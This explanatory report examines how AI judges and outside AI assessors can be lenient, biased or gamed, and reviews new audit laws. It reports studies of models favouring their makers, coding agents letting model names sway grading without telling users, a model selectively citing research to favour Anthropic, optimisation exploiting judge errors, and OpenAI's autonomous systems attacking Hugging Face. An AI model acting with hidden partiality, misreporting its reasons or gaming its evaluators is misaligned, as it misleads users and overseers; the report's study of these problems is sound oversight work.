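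Broad principles leave a judge more discretion than detailed rules do. In *A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation*, Sarkar (2026) tested judges on two principles of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, using 168 invented promotions for cryptoassets. The strongest judge was gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download. It was right 96 per cent of the time about whether ordinary promotions were "fair, clear and not misleading", but only 74 per cent of the time about whether they helped to "deliver good outcomes" for customers.

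Sarkar's published scores imply that nearly all the model's errors on the second principle were false passes, and that it passed about half of the non-compliant promotions. Yet given a random compliant promotion and a random non-compliant one, the model would have scored the compliant one higher about 98 per cent of the time. It could tell them apart, but its threshold for passing was too low.

When Sarkar added short reassurances to non-compliant promotions, such as a statement that the client could absorb a total loss, accuracy on the second principle fell to 27 per cent, while accuracy on the first stayed at 92 per cent. A marketing team that added a reassurance after each flag might get the same result without meaning to deceive anyone. The evidence is thin, because only 28 promotions had added wording, Sarkar alone set the labels, and the same model wrote the promotions and judged them.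 A second judge model, from another developer, often gave different verdicts on the reworded promotions, so the outcome may depend heavily on which model a firm uses.

The wording of a question may make small models lean towards passing a case. In *Who judges the judges?*, Dussert (2026) tested four models small enough to run on a laptop, using 49 cases about topics such as privacy and transparency. For each case, the models answered four questions with "true" for compliant or "false" for a violation. In the simplest format, they tended to answer "true" whatever the text contained. Sometimes a model correctly described a violation in its written reason but still answered "true". Dussert suspects that training models to be helpful leads them to associate "true" with a cooperative reply, but doesn't report how often the problem occurred.

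Telling the models to look for violations before answering reduced this tendency. Even so, they matched the labels on only 52 to 72 per cent of questions, and reordering the questions moved one model's result on privacy by 25 percentage points. Dussert calls these results preliminary, with ten cases or fewer for each subject.

Larger models can also miss violations more often than they wrongly flag compliant replies. In Yang and colleagues' simulated customer service calls, GPT-5 caught between 78 and 84 per cent of planted violations, depending on the industry. It got about 92 per cent of compliant replies right, although for those it also had to name the right guideline. GPT-4o caught little more than half of the violations. Both models would probably miss a smaller share in practice, because the team chose violations that another judge model had missed.

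The same tendency appears outside compliance. *OSReward* (2026) tested models that judge whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer. The judges wrongly accepted failures three times as often as they wrongly rejected successes, and even for the strongest judges the ratio was about two to one. A few models, including GPT-5.2, wrongly rejected successes more often. The judges relied far more on the agent's own account than on screenshots, so they often missed failures when the agent claimed success. Compliance judges usually have only the company's own account to read.

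Having several AI judges vote doesn't correct errors they share. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) finds that AI judges recognise valid answers well but invalid ones poorly, and that ordinary voting can't make up for this. It proposes using cases with known answers to estimate each judge's errors and correct for them.

Such a correction matters because a lenient judge doesn't flatter every firm equally. The pass rate it reports is

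reported pass rate = (share compliant × share of compliant cases passed) + (share in violation × share of violations passed)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a judge that passes 90 per cent of good cases and 30 per cent of bad ones. A firm with 50 per cent good cases would get a reported pass rate of 45 + 15 = 60 per cent. A firm with 95 per cent good cases would get 85.5 + 1.5 = 87 per cent. The judge overstates the first firm's compliance and understates the second's, shrinking the gap between them from 45 percentage points to 27. Anyone who knows the judge's two error rates can calculate the true figures, but estimating those rates requires independent labels.

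### Whether models favour their makers

AI companies can use their own models to assess their own products, so a model's loyalty to its maker would create a conflict of interest even if nobody had tuned the model to be loyal. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) preregistered their method and asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. The 25 prompts included questions about whether the story was accurate and whether it was a reason to boycott the company. Judge models scored how favourable each answer was.

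Finke and Casper measured how much more favourably a company's models rated stories about that company, after adjusting for the fact that some models rate every company more favourably and some stories are more damaging than others. On a scale where 1 would mean complete favour for the maker and complete disfavour for every other company, they found partiality of 0.148 for xAI, 0.082 for DeepSeek, 0.047 for Anthropic and 0.036 for OpenAI. xAI's figure equals about 0.6 points on the five-point scale that the judges used, and OpenAI's about 0.14. They found no clear evidence of partiality for Alibaba, Meta or Google.

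At all four companies with a measurable effect, the newest model tested was the least partial. Developers may be fixing the problem, or newer models may be better at recognising a test. The experiment can't show whether companies deliberately trained their models to be partial. Finke and Casper suggest the partiality could also be a side effect of training on company documents, or that the models could have developed it without either.

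The partiality disappeared when the same companies' models acted as judges. Estimates of how much more favourably they scored answers when the story was about their own maker ranged from −0.005 to 0.016, all too small to distinguish from zero. These judges were given a detailed rubric and weren't told which model had written the answer.

An AI judge may behave differently when it can see who made the work it is judging. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.7) and OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.4), to pick the best of four answers to each question in a file. One model had written all the answers, but the file attributed them at random to two Claude models and two OpenAI models. A fair grader would have chosen each name 25 per cent of the time.

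Claude Code and Codex both preferred answers attributed to more capable models. On general chat questions, each also preferred its own company's older flagship model to the competitor's. On mathematical proofs, Claude Code chose answers attributed to Claude Opus 3 in 37 per cent of cases and those attributed to GPT-4o in 26 per cent, while Codex treated the two equally. These preferences didn't match the capability ratings that the models gave when asked directly, which is evidence against explaining them by different beliefs about which older model was better. In the reports to the user that the team checked, neither agent mentioned that the names had influenced its choices.

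Instructions helped when they were specific. Telling the agents to read only the columns needed for a fair assessment removed the bias from Claude Code but not from Codex. Telling them to read only the questions and answers removed it from both. Deleting the names from the file would be safer still, because the agents then couldn't use them.

Favouritism can also take forms that are harder to remove. In one test by Betley and colleagues, a user choosing between jobs at two named companies asked models for research on whether interesting work matters more than better pay. Claude Fable 5 cited a well-known paper on making dull jobs more meaningful in 50 per cent of its replies when Anthropic was offering the less interesting job, but in 15 per cent when the user would have been leaving Anthropic. It mentioned a possible conflict of interest in about 55 per cent of replies about an Anthropic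 offer. In this test, OpenAI's models showed no favouritism and Google's showed a slight bias against Google. The team warns against using its tests to rank companies because it developed most of them on Claude models.

A compliance judge that selected evidence this way could describe every document it cited accurately and still reach a slanted verdict. To detect the slant, a reviewer would have to check what evidence the judge had left out.

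The best evidence against strong favouritism in compliance verdicts comes from replacing the judge model. In *BMMS*, Rhodes and Singer (2026) of Confidential Core AI made test prompts from rules in documents such as FINRA's guidance, EU law and the conduct specifications that OpenAI and Anthropic publish for their own models. Various models answered these prompts, and a Claude model judged whether each answer followed the rule. The researchers then had a Google model rejudge 1,732 of these answers and an OpenAI model rejudge 940.

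If the Claude judge had favoured Claude models, their scores should have fallen relative to the others when another company's model replaced it as judge. Their scores changed little relative to the average change for all models, by between −0.017 and +0.045 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two new judges ranked the models identically, and their ranking differed from the Claude judge's only in the order of two models whose scores were 0.02 apart.

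The judges disagreed much more about how strict to be. On average, Google's judge gave scores 0.037 higher than Claude's, while OpenAI's gave scores 0.098 lower. One model's score varied by 0.216 across judges. Depending on the judge, GPT-4o broke between 22.5 and 42.5 per cent of the strictest rules tested from OpenAI's own specification. A firm could therefore nearly halve its measured violation rate by choosing the most lenient judge, even if no judge was biased towards anyone. These differences make rating shopping possible. They matter a great deal when each firm chooses its own judge and has to reach a fixed pass mark, but less when a regulator ranks firms with a single judge.

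These findings are compatible if favouritism depends largely on whether a judge is told whose work it is reading. The judges in *BMMS* received the rule, the prompt and the answer, while the agents that showed favouritism in Betley and colleagues' experiment could read the names. But hiding names may not be enough if a judge favours its own style. Dussert cites a hiring experiment by Jiannan Xu and colleagues (2025), in which models favoured job applications written by a model from their own family, with a bias of 67 to 82 per cent. In Dussert's own tests, none of the four small models scored its own answers higher than the others' answers, perhaps because a checklist leaves less room for preferences about style. The risk is greatest for a firm that uses the same model to draft and check its advertisements.

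Most of this evidence comes from short texts. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), which examines papers written by AI research agents, points out that checking integrity is a different kind of task. The judge has to read a long report, search a large collection of files and decide whether the files support particular statements. This gives it more chances to overlook something inconvenient than comparing two paragraphs does.

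### What training changes

Training can change a judge's leniency by far more than the favouritism found so far. After Yang and colleagues trained a small model on airline calls, it caught far more violations in healthcare calls than before and outperformed GPT-5, by 89 per cent to 78, even though it had learned from reasoning that GPT-5 wrote. A tuned judge can therefore do well outside the industry it was trained on.

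That is still a fairly easy test of how well the training carries over, because the calls in every industry came from the same simulator and the same procedure planted the violations. A judge trained on a firm's past advertisements would face a harder change when the firm launched a new product or customers began using new slang.

Even a few examples can have uneven effects. Dussert added five labelled examples for each subject to the judges' instructions, without further training. Agreement with the labels rose by between 5 and 12 percentage points for three of the four models. The fourth model's overall agreement hardly changed, but it rose by 44 points on one subject and fell by 30 on another. The exact figures are unreliable because there were so few cases, but a firm that checked only the average would have concluded that the examples made no difference to that model.

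Neither experiment tested the effect of lenient labels. Even honest labels can vary widely in leniency. In *AIReg-Bench*, one legal annotator scored excerpts 0.92 points lower than the group and another scored them 0.60 points higher, a wider gap than the one between the strictest and most lenient models. A firm would probably get a much more lenient judge by training it on the second annotator's scores than on the first's, and could still truthfully say that a legal expert had supplied every label.

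### Optimising against a fixed judge

A firm can also leave its judge unchanged and train the system that the judge assesses. For example, it might train a model to write advertisements by rewarding it each time the judge passes a draft. The model can then learn to exploit the judge's mistakes as well as to follow the rule.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) showed in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that optimising answers against an AI judge can eventually make them worse, even as the judge scores them higher. Human verdicts are expensive, so they treated a large model's verdicts as correct and trained smaller judges on its labels. They then optimised a language model's answers against one of the small judges, either by generating many answers and keeping the one it scored highest or by training the language model further. The small judge's scores kept rising, while the large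 model's scores rose at first and then fell.

When they kept the best of many answers, the true improvement followed a simple curve:

true improvement = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the model would normally write. The constant α reflects how much real quality the judge can detect, and β reflects how quickly its mistakes take over. Quality peaks when d reaches α/(2β), and the improvement is gone by α/β. Quality began to decline later when the judge was larger or trained on more labels.

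A simple example shows why the judge's score overstates the improvement. Suppose that drafts vary in quality and that the judge's errors vary by just as much. If the firm generates ten drafts and keeps the one with the highest score, that score will be about 2.2 standard deviations of draft quality above average, but the draft's real quality will be only about 1.1 above, so half of the apparent improvement is error. The chosen draft is still better than average, but quality starts to fall when the search reaches unusual drafts on which the judge makes much bigger mistakes than it did in testing.

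Yang and colleagues ran a search of this kind to make their benchmark difficult. They had a model write several versions of each violation and kept only those that a judge missed. If the judge detected them all, the model revised them, for up to three rounds. This produced violations that GPT-5 missed about a fifth of the time. A firm that redrafted an advertisement until its judge passed it would be running much the same search, whatever its staff intended. Its judge could perform poorly on the drafts that survived this process despite an excellent record on ordinary drafts.

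### Private testing before a score is published

AI developers already use an outside assessor's scores to choose among versions of a model. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that shows users answers from two anonymous models and ranks the models by which answers users prefer. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues reported that Chatbot Arena let some large developers test many versions privately and publish only the result they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing its Llama 4 models.

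If 27 versions were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best score would be about two standard errors too high. Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 17 points apart, with several other models between them. Some of the team worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, but that doesn't affect the calculation.

The leaderboard's operators replied that any developer could test several versions, and that one developer's choice to run more tests doesn't mean the others are treated unfairly. They also objected to treating the versions as equally good, since choosing a version that really is better is ordinary product development. They added that a published model keeps collecting new votes, so any advantage from a lucky early score soon fades.

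The last point is a good answer to the problem of luck, as long as the new votes count for enough and the developer releases the version it tested. It doesn't help if the chosen version has learned to please the voters in ways that other users wouldn't value, since new voters of the same kind would favor it again. Developers that run more private tests would also have more chances to find such a version.

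A compliance verdict usually lacks even the protection of new votes, because the assessor might not look at a product again until its certificate expires. A firm that privately tested 27 versions of a system and submitted the best would keep the full benefit of a lucky result. Retesting the chosen version on cases not used to choose it would remove that advantage.

### Tuning with a stake in the verdict

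There seems to be no published experiment in which a regulated firm, or people acting as one, tuned a compliance judge while having a stake in its verdicts. In early 2026, Marino and colleagues knew of no model fine-tuned to judge compliance with AI regulation. The argument that firms would make their own judges lenient therefore rests on how banks, auditors and rating agencies have behaved, and on evidence that each step in tuning can change a judge's verdicts.

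The nearest experiment put pressure on untuned models. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (Wang, 2026) gave models from four families, in twelve settings, the role of a senior associate auditing an invented manufacturer. In one case, the company had set aside $850,000 for customers who might not pay, while the audit team expected about $1.9 to $2 million. After the model made an initial estimate, the partner in charge, a colleague of equal rank, a reviewer from another firm or the client's chief financial officer told it that the figure was too high or too low, without offering new evidence.

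The models changed their estimates under pressure from the partner, the colleague and the outside reviewer, but in most settings not under pressure from the client. Some models moved their estimates only towards the more cautious figure, and others moved them in either direction. In some versions, the partner or the client also hinted at a career benefit. This made the models less likely to change their estimates, and their responses described the offer as a threat to their independence.

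These models resisted the kind of influence that auditors' independence rules address, but changed their judgements when colleagues objected without giving reasons. That is a weakness in an in-house judge, because the people who want an advertisement released are colleagues. A campaign manager who tells the judge that a flag is too strict may be more likely to change its judgement than one who offers it an incentive. Wang recommends letting a model revise a judgement only when someone provides new evidence, and deciding in advance who may challenge it.

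The experiment can't show how a judge would turn out if the people tuning it had a stake in its verdicts. The model gains nothing from a promotion described in its instructions, whereas the staff who label examples and set the threshold may have real bonuses and budgets at stake. They also don't need to persuade the model, since they can retrain it. A direct test would give several teams the same model and labelled cases, pay some teams for accuracy and others for reducing flags, and compare their judges on cases none of them had seen.

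## Who pays AI assessors now, and what the new laws require

Developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models, generally choose their outside assessors and decide what those assessors can see. Until recently, the assessors mostly tested what a model could do and looked for safety problems its developer had missed. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. The promise followed an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Anthropic had already made a similar pledge. People in the field call assessors who work inside a company this way embedded evaluators.

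### Who chooses the assessors and who pays

Anthropic's arrangement closely resembles issuer-pays, because the evaluator will judge the company that pays its fee. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators. Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better, but that doesn't change Accenture's incentives.

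OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the organisations OpenAI chose for its first pilots, which it announced on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes many of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it will examine at OpenAI | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
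| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception and manipulation | Six weeks, with one public report |
| Goodfire | Training runs, by analysing what happens inside the model | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

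*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from the nonprofit research lab Transluce, says that neither the lab nor its staff will take money from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI will cover computing costs and provide devices and a workspace.

But an assessor can depend on a company that pays it nothing. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's embedded team and decides whether to grant requests for more access. The two organisations also plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, but haven't settled the details. The pilot runs from early December to about mid-January, so Transluce may be writing its report while it negotiates for future access. In the supplier factories that Short and colleagues studied, control over the choice of auditor may have mattered more than who paid. If the same is true here, refusing a fee removes only part of OpenAI's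 influence.

Goodfire has a different relationship with OpenAI. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a news report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but an outsider should probably read it as technical help rather than as an assessment of OpenAI.

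Philanthropy pays for some AI assessment, but Tech Policy Press describes it as too unpredictable and too small to support the field. Government testers could avoid depending on developers altogether, but the US government's AI-testing centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing reports, and the White House's involvement has raised doubts about its independence, according to NetNewsLedger's *White House involvement raises questions about independence of U.S. AI testing* (2026).

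Ordinary businesses that sell AI products can buy assessments from a more conventional market, in which accountants already examine companies' security controls under a scheme called SOC 2. The American accountants' professional body, the AICPA, now offers these examinations together with AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents. AIUC-1 includes technical tests every quarter, which should limit how long a company benefits from a lucky result.

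### What OpenAI's assessors can see and publish

The pilots give assessors much less access than Altman promised. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and to selected internal tests, many transcripts and the models' raw reasoning.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has pre-approved. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx considers interviews important because employees can tell assessors what the assessors are missing.

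OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. These points are reasonable for a first attempt, but an employee with damaging information may still not want the company to know they spoke to an assessor.

Restrictions on publication matter as much as access. Apollo can't publish information from employee discussions unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, which may be the ones outsiders know least about. Its complete findings will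 go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Both organisations can disclose that OpenAI's restrictions affected their conclusions. Transluce will also list the access it requested and what OpenAI declined. This is a useful protection because readers can draw conclusions from a refusal without seeing what was withheld. Buyers in Stahl and Strausz's model make a similar inference when a product has no certificate.

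*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix the problems assessors find before the assessors publish them. A delay can protect the public if the report describes a weakness that attackers could use. But readers need to know which problems the assessor found before the repairs, because a report on the repaired system alone would be little evidence of how well the company had been managing its risks.

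### The evaluators' own conditions

On 18 September, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations published an open letter through the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate in physics, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions:

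1. Evaluators should be independent. No frontier developer should own or govern them, do other significant business with them or make a reward depend on their findings.
2. Each developer should use several evaluators with different expertise and let them report disagreements.
3. Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and speak directly to the board. Developers may request only time-limited redactions for a few purposes, such as privacy and security.
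4. Developers should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators should have funding that survives such conclusions.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments.

The first condition permits a flat fee, so it doesn't rule out Anthropic's payment to Accenture. It could still rule out Accenture if the firm does significant other business with Anthropic, as consulting firms often do with technology companies. The fourth condition is important because an assessor paid a flat fee can still hope to be hired again.

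OpenAI's pilots satisfy some of these conditions. OpenAI has appointed several organisations, and Transluce can take disputes directly to the board's committee. The pilots fall short on access, and OpenAI's right to request the removal of "other non-public information" is broader than the letter would allow.

The Forum has also published a standard called AEF-1, which sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations and includes a checklist. Under the standard, the company being assessed must not exercise organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must disclose relevant conflicts of interest. Transluce plans to use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its pilot, and METR included the checklist in a May report on frontier risks.

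### Criticism of the evaluators' independence

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) doubts that the Forum's members are independent enough to earn public trust. He describes a network in which billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities, those charities support evaluators, and staff move among all of them. For example, the head of Guidelight, an organisation in the Forum's network, previously advised OpenAI on policy and worked for a philanthropic funder.

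Under METR's own test, a conflict exists if a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would trust the assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman thinks many of these ties would fail that test. He expects defenders to reply that some donors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold their shares. He answers that the concern is the structure and how the public sees it, whatever each person intends.

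People involved in the Forum responded by directing him to AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, then argued that the standard has serious gaps. Its employment question covers only whether evaluation staff work for the company or a direct competitor at the same time, not whether they left such a job last month or have an offer for next month. By comparison, the journal PNAS treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

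Bak-Coleman gives a recent example. While METR was assessing Anthropic, a member of its team was discussing a job there, yet the report's answer to the question about simultaneous employment was "No". The answer was correct, and he learned of the talks from METR's own disclosures. AEF-1's general duty to disclose conflicts may have covered them, but a less scrupulous evaluator could have completed that part of the checklist truthfully without mentioning them.

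Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 doesn't expressly stop a competitor from controlling an evaluator, though it requires disclosure of a competitor's shareholding. In April 2025, Anthropic invested in Goodfire, which is now assessing OpenAI. The public announcements don't indicate that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, but if it did, it would presumably benefit from a harsh verdict. The standard also allows an evaluator's donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and it can't stop a developer from using future access as leverage. In Bak-Coleman's hypothetical example, an evaluator fears that he will lose both a job offer and his next invitation if his report is anything less than glowing.

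The evidence shows many ties between evaluators and the industry, but it doesn't show that any of them softened a verdict. Nobody has back-checked these assessments as Duflo and colleagues did with pollution readings. METR's report on Anthropic, published in November, was not reassuring. It found that AI was significantly speeding up the company's model development, and NPR reports that it prompted new worries about AI systems building their successors. Much of the philanthropic money comes from people concerned about catastrophic risks, who might welcome an alarming report more than a comforting one. So donors' beliefs and investments could push evaluators in opposite directions. Companies' leverage over future access is more worrying because it consistently favours the company being assessed.

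### What Illinois requires

Several US states have begun to regulate assessments, while the White House has relied on voluntary promises and the EU is developing its own criteria.

| Measure | What it does | Timing | Rule on independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Requires yearly outside audits of large frontier developers | Audits from 1 January 2028 | Screening for conflicts of interest |
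| California AB 1405 | Requires AI auditors to register | Registry by 1 January 2029 | No job-seeking during the audit, and no interest likely to impair independence |
| California SB 813 | Has a state agency designate expert verification organisations | Agency must act by 1 January 2028 | Agency to develop procedures and criteria |
| White House accord | Commits six companies to outside assessment | Signed 29 September 2026 | None defined |
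| EU AI Office proposal | Would score evaluators on qualifications and independence | Under development | Freedom from the developer's managerial, financial and operational influence |

Illinois's measure is the strongest of these because developers can't avoid an audit. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records that it passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0. The law firm DWT treated it as enacted when it went to the governor in June. According to DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), it covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and have an independent auditor check their compliance every year. The act also sets rules for the auditor's competence and access to information, and for publishing the results.

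Neither summary describes the state assigning or paying auditors, so the developer presumably does both. The developer also writes the risk framework. The act specifies ten topics that the framework must address, but if the developer's commitments are vague or undemanding, even a strict auditor may find little to fault. This gives the developer some of the control that a firm has when it writes the rubric for its own judge model.

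The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which is modest for companies of this size. Even for a developer that just reaches the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. Public embarrassment may be a bigger deterrent. Illinois also requires an anonymous internal reporting process for employees, which raises the chance that somebody will expose a problem the auditor missed.

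Gujarat's experience is a reason for caution, because yearly audits were compulsory there too, and auditors chosen and paid by the plants hid most violations. AI developers attract far more public attention than textile plants, so their auditors have more to lose from a scandal. But Illinois appears to have left out random assignment, central payment and back-checks, the features that Duflo and colleagues tested.

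### California's rules for auditors

California's two new laws regulate AI assessors but don't require developers to hire them. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct the AI audits covered by AB 1405. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes a public registry where people can report misconduct. The state can investigate, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. Every audit report must include a signed statement that the auditor followed the law.

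Earlier drafts of the law barred auditors from accepting a job with a client within 12 months of completing an audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final law bars auditors from seeking, negotiating or accepting a job with the client only while they are taking part in the audit.

Suppose an audit ends on 30 June. Under the earlier drafts, the auditor couldn't have joined the client for 12 months, but could apparently have discussed the job during the audit. Under the final law, the auditor can't discuss a job until the audit ends, but could start work on 1 July. The final rule would prohibit the kind of job talks that Bak-Coleman criticises. But an auditor could still be lenient in the hope of an offer the next day, which the 12-month wait would have made less attractive.

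The final law also replaces the ban on recent employees with a broader test. An auditor can't accept an audit if any interest or connection, financial or otherwise, seems likely to compromise their independence or objectivity. This could cover family ties and investments that a 12-month employment ban would miss. But it requires a judgement in each case, and its effect will depend on how strictly the state interprets it. An audit fee is itself a financial connection to the client, but the state will probably allow ordinary fees, because otherwise no auditor could charge the company it audits.

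Licensed accountants are exempt from some of the reporting and independence rules if they meet certain conditions. The California Board of Accountancy would investigate complaints against them. This keeps accountants from facing two sets of rules, but makes the protection depend partly on how well the board understands AI audits.

SB 813 creates a separate category of independent verification organisations. A state agency will designate organisations with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing assessment methods. The agency must also convene working groups on standards, and each designated organisation must report annually to the agency and the legislature.

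CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes an early version of the law that went much further. The attorney general would have designated private organisations to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, a court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. This defence would have given developers a reason to favour whichever certifier was easiest to satisfy. The final law does not include the presumption.

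Removing the benefit reduces the demand for lenient verdicts, but it also gives developers less reason to seek verification. California has therefore avoided one danger of regulatory reliance but risks having few developers use the system. Designation could still become valuable if customers, insurers or courts begin to rely on it.

### The White House accord and other proposals

The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of protection. Companies should control risks during training and deployment, have an internal team check those controls, have an outside auditor or evaluator assess them, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord is voluntary.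 Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

The accord doesn't define who is qualified to be an outside assessor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped to design the controls it was assessing, or agree a scope that left out the main risks. Desai's firm sells AI assessments and would benefit from stricter qualifications, but the accord does leave these terms undefined. OpenAI presents its pilots as fulfilling the accord, and without definitions that claim would be hard to dispute.

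A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would have outside experts evaluate whether AI companies' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. A Fortune article (2026) supports the bill partly because it would create a market for independent verification and attract engineers, auditors and eventually insurers. More assessors would help with the shortage of expertise. But if developers could choose freely among assessors, the assessors might compete by being lenient, as New York's car inspection stations seem to have done.

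The EU is considering a more detailed approach. Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and mitigate systemic risks, a process that includes outside evaluators. In July, the AI Office, which enforces these rules, presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposal for scoring evaluators. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports that the experts generally liked the proposal but had concerns, and suggested changes to the criteria for financial and managerial independence. A score could distinguish an evaluator that takes a small fee from one that depends on a single developer for most of its income, whereas registration treats them alike. The AI Office may still change its views.

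### Whether the standards and auditors exist yet

Opponents of mandatory audits can reasonably ask what auditors would check and who the auditors would be. OpenAI says there are no standards for embedded evaluations, and Huo's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports doubts about the science and the evaluators' independence. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) supports outside assessment but says it is notoriously difficult to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know. Experts also disagree about which risks matter most and how they might arise.

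A mandatory audit without a clear standard could give the public false confidence and would make it easier for a developer to shop for a favourable assessor. The timetable adds to the problem, because the first mandatory audits may take place before there is much experience with either state system. Illinois's audits begin on the same day as California's deadline for acting on verification organisations, and a year before its deadline for the registry.

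A long wait for complete standards would give the companies more influence over the rules that auditors eventually apply, because under the accord the companies themselves will meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. Early audits could also show which requirements assessors interpret differently, provided the assessors publish enough detail for others to compare.

The shortage of auditors is harder to fix with rules. Fortune notes that most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the companies that build the models, so many of the people best able to assess a developer have recently worked for one or may soon want to. PNAS's 48-month rule requires only disclosure, but a ban covering the same period would exclude many of them. Regulators could begin by requiring assessors to disclose several years of employment and any current job talks, then restrict hiring more tightly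 as more people become qualified.

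## Options for third-party AI assessment

An outside assessor may be lenient because the developer chose it, because it hopes for more work, because the law rewards any favourable verdict, or because nobody checks its findings. Even if every assessor is honest, the developer can hide opinions it dislikes. No single reform deals with all these problems. The Gujarat trial is the best evidence that a combination of reforms can work. Several other reforms have a track record from the rules that the US and the EU wrote for rating agencies after 2008.

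| Option | What it blocks | Evidence | Main cost | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral body assigns assessors | Shopping, and leniency to win clients | Gujarat trial, Italian town audits | Poorer match of skills to system | Someone captures the body |
| A pooled levy pays | Dependence on one client's fee | Gujarat trial, as part of a package | Fees for developers | Developers still choose the assessor, or leave the pool |
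| Users or insurers pay | Dependence on the developer's fee | Mixed record in bond ratings | Users must agree to share the bill | Payers also want a favourable verdict |
| Rotation | Long, friendly relationships | Weak | Each newcomer must learn the system | Developer picks a lenient successor |
| Disclosure of every engagement | Hidden bad opinions | Mostly theory | Small | Informal previews leave no record |
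| Public back-checks | False passes that stay hidden | Gujarat trial, as part of a package | Skilled public staff | Too few checks, or no agreed standard |
| Liability | Leniency without a penalty | Ratings after 2010 became more cautious | Legal costs | Assessors fail everyone or refuse work |
| Accreditation and registration | Unqualified assessors | Weak | Fewer assessors | Certificates replace checks |
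| Government staff | Commercial pressure | Little so far | Competitive salaries | Political pressure, secrecy |

### Taking away the legal reward

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main US response to the financial crisis, required federal agencies to remove credit ratings from their rules. In Opp and colleagues' model, this change should make uninformative ratings less profitable to sell.

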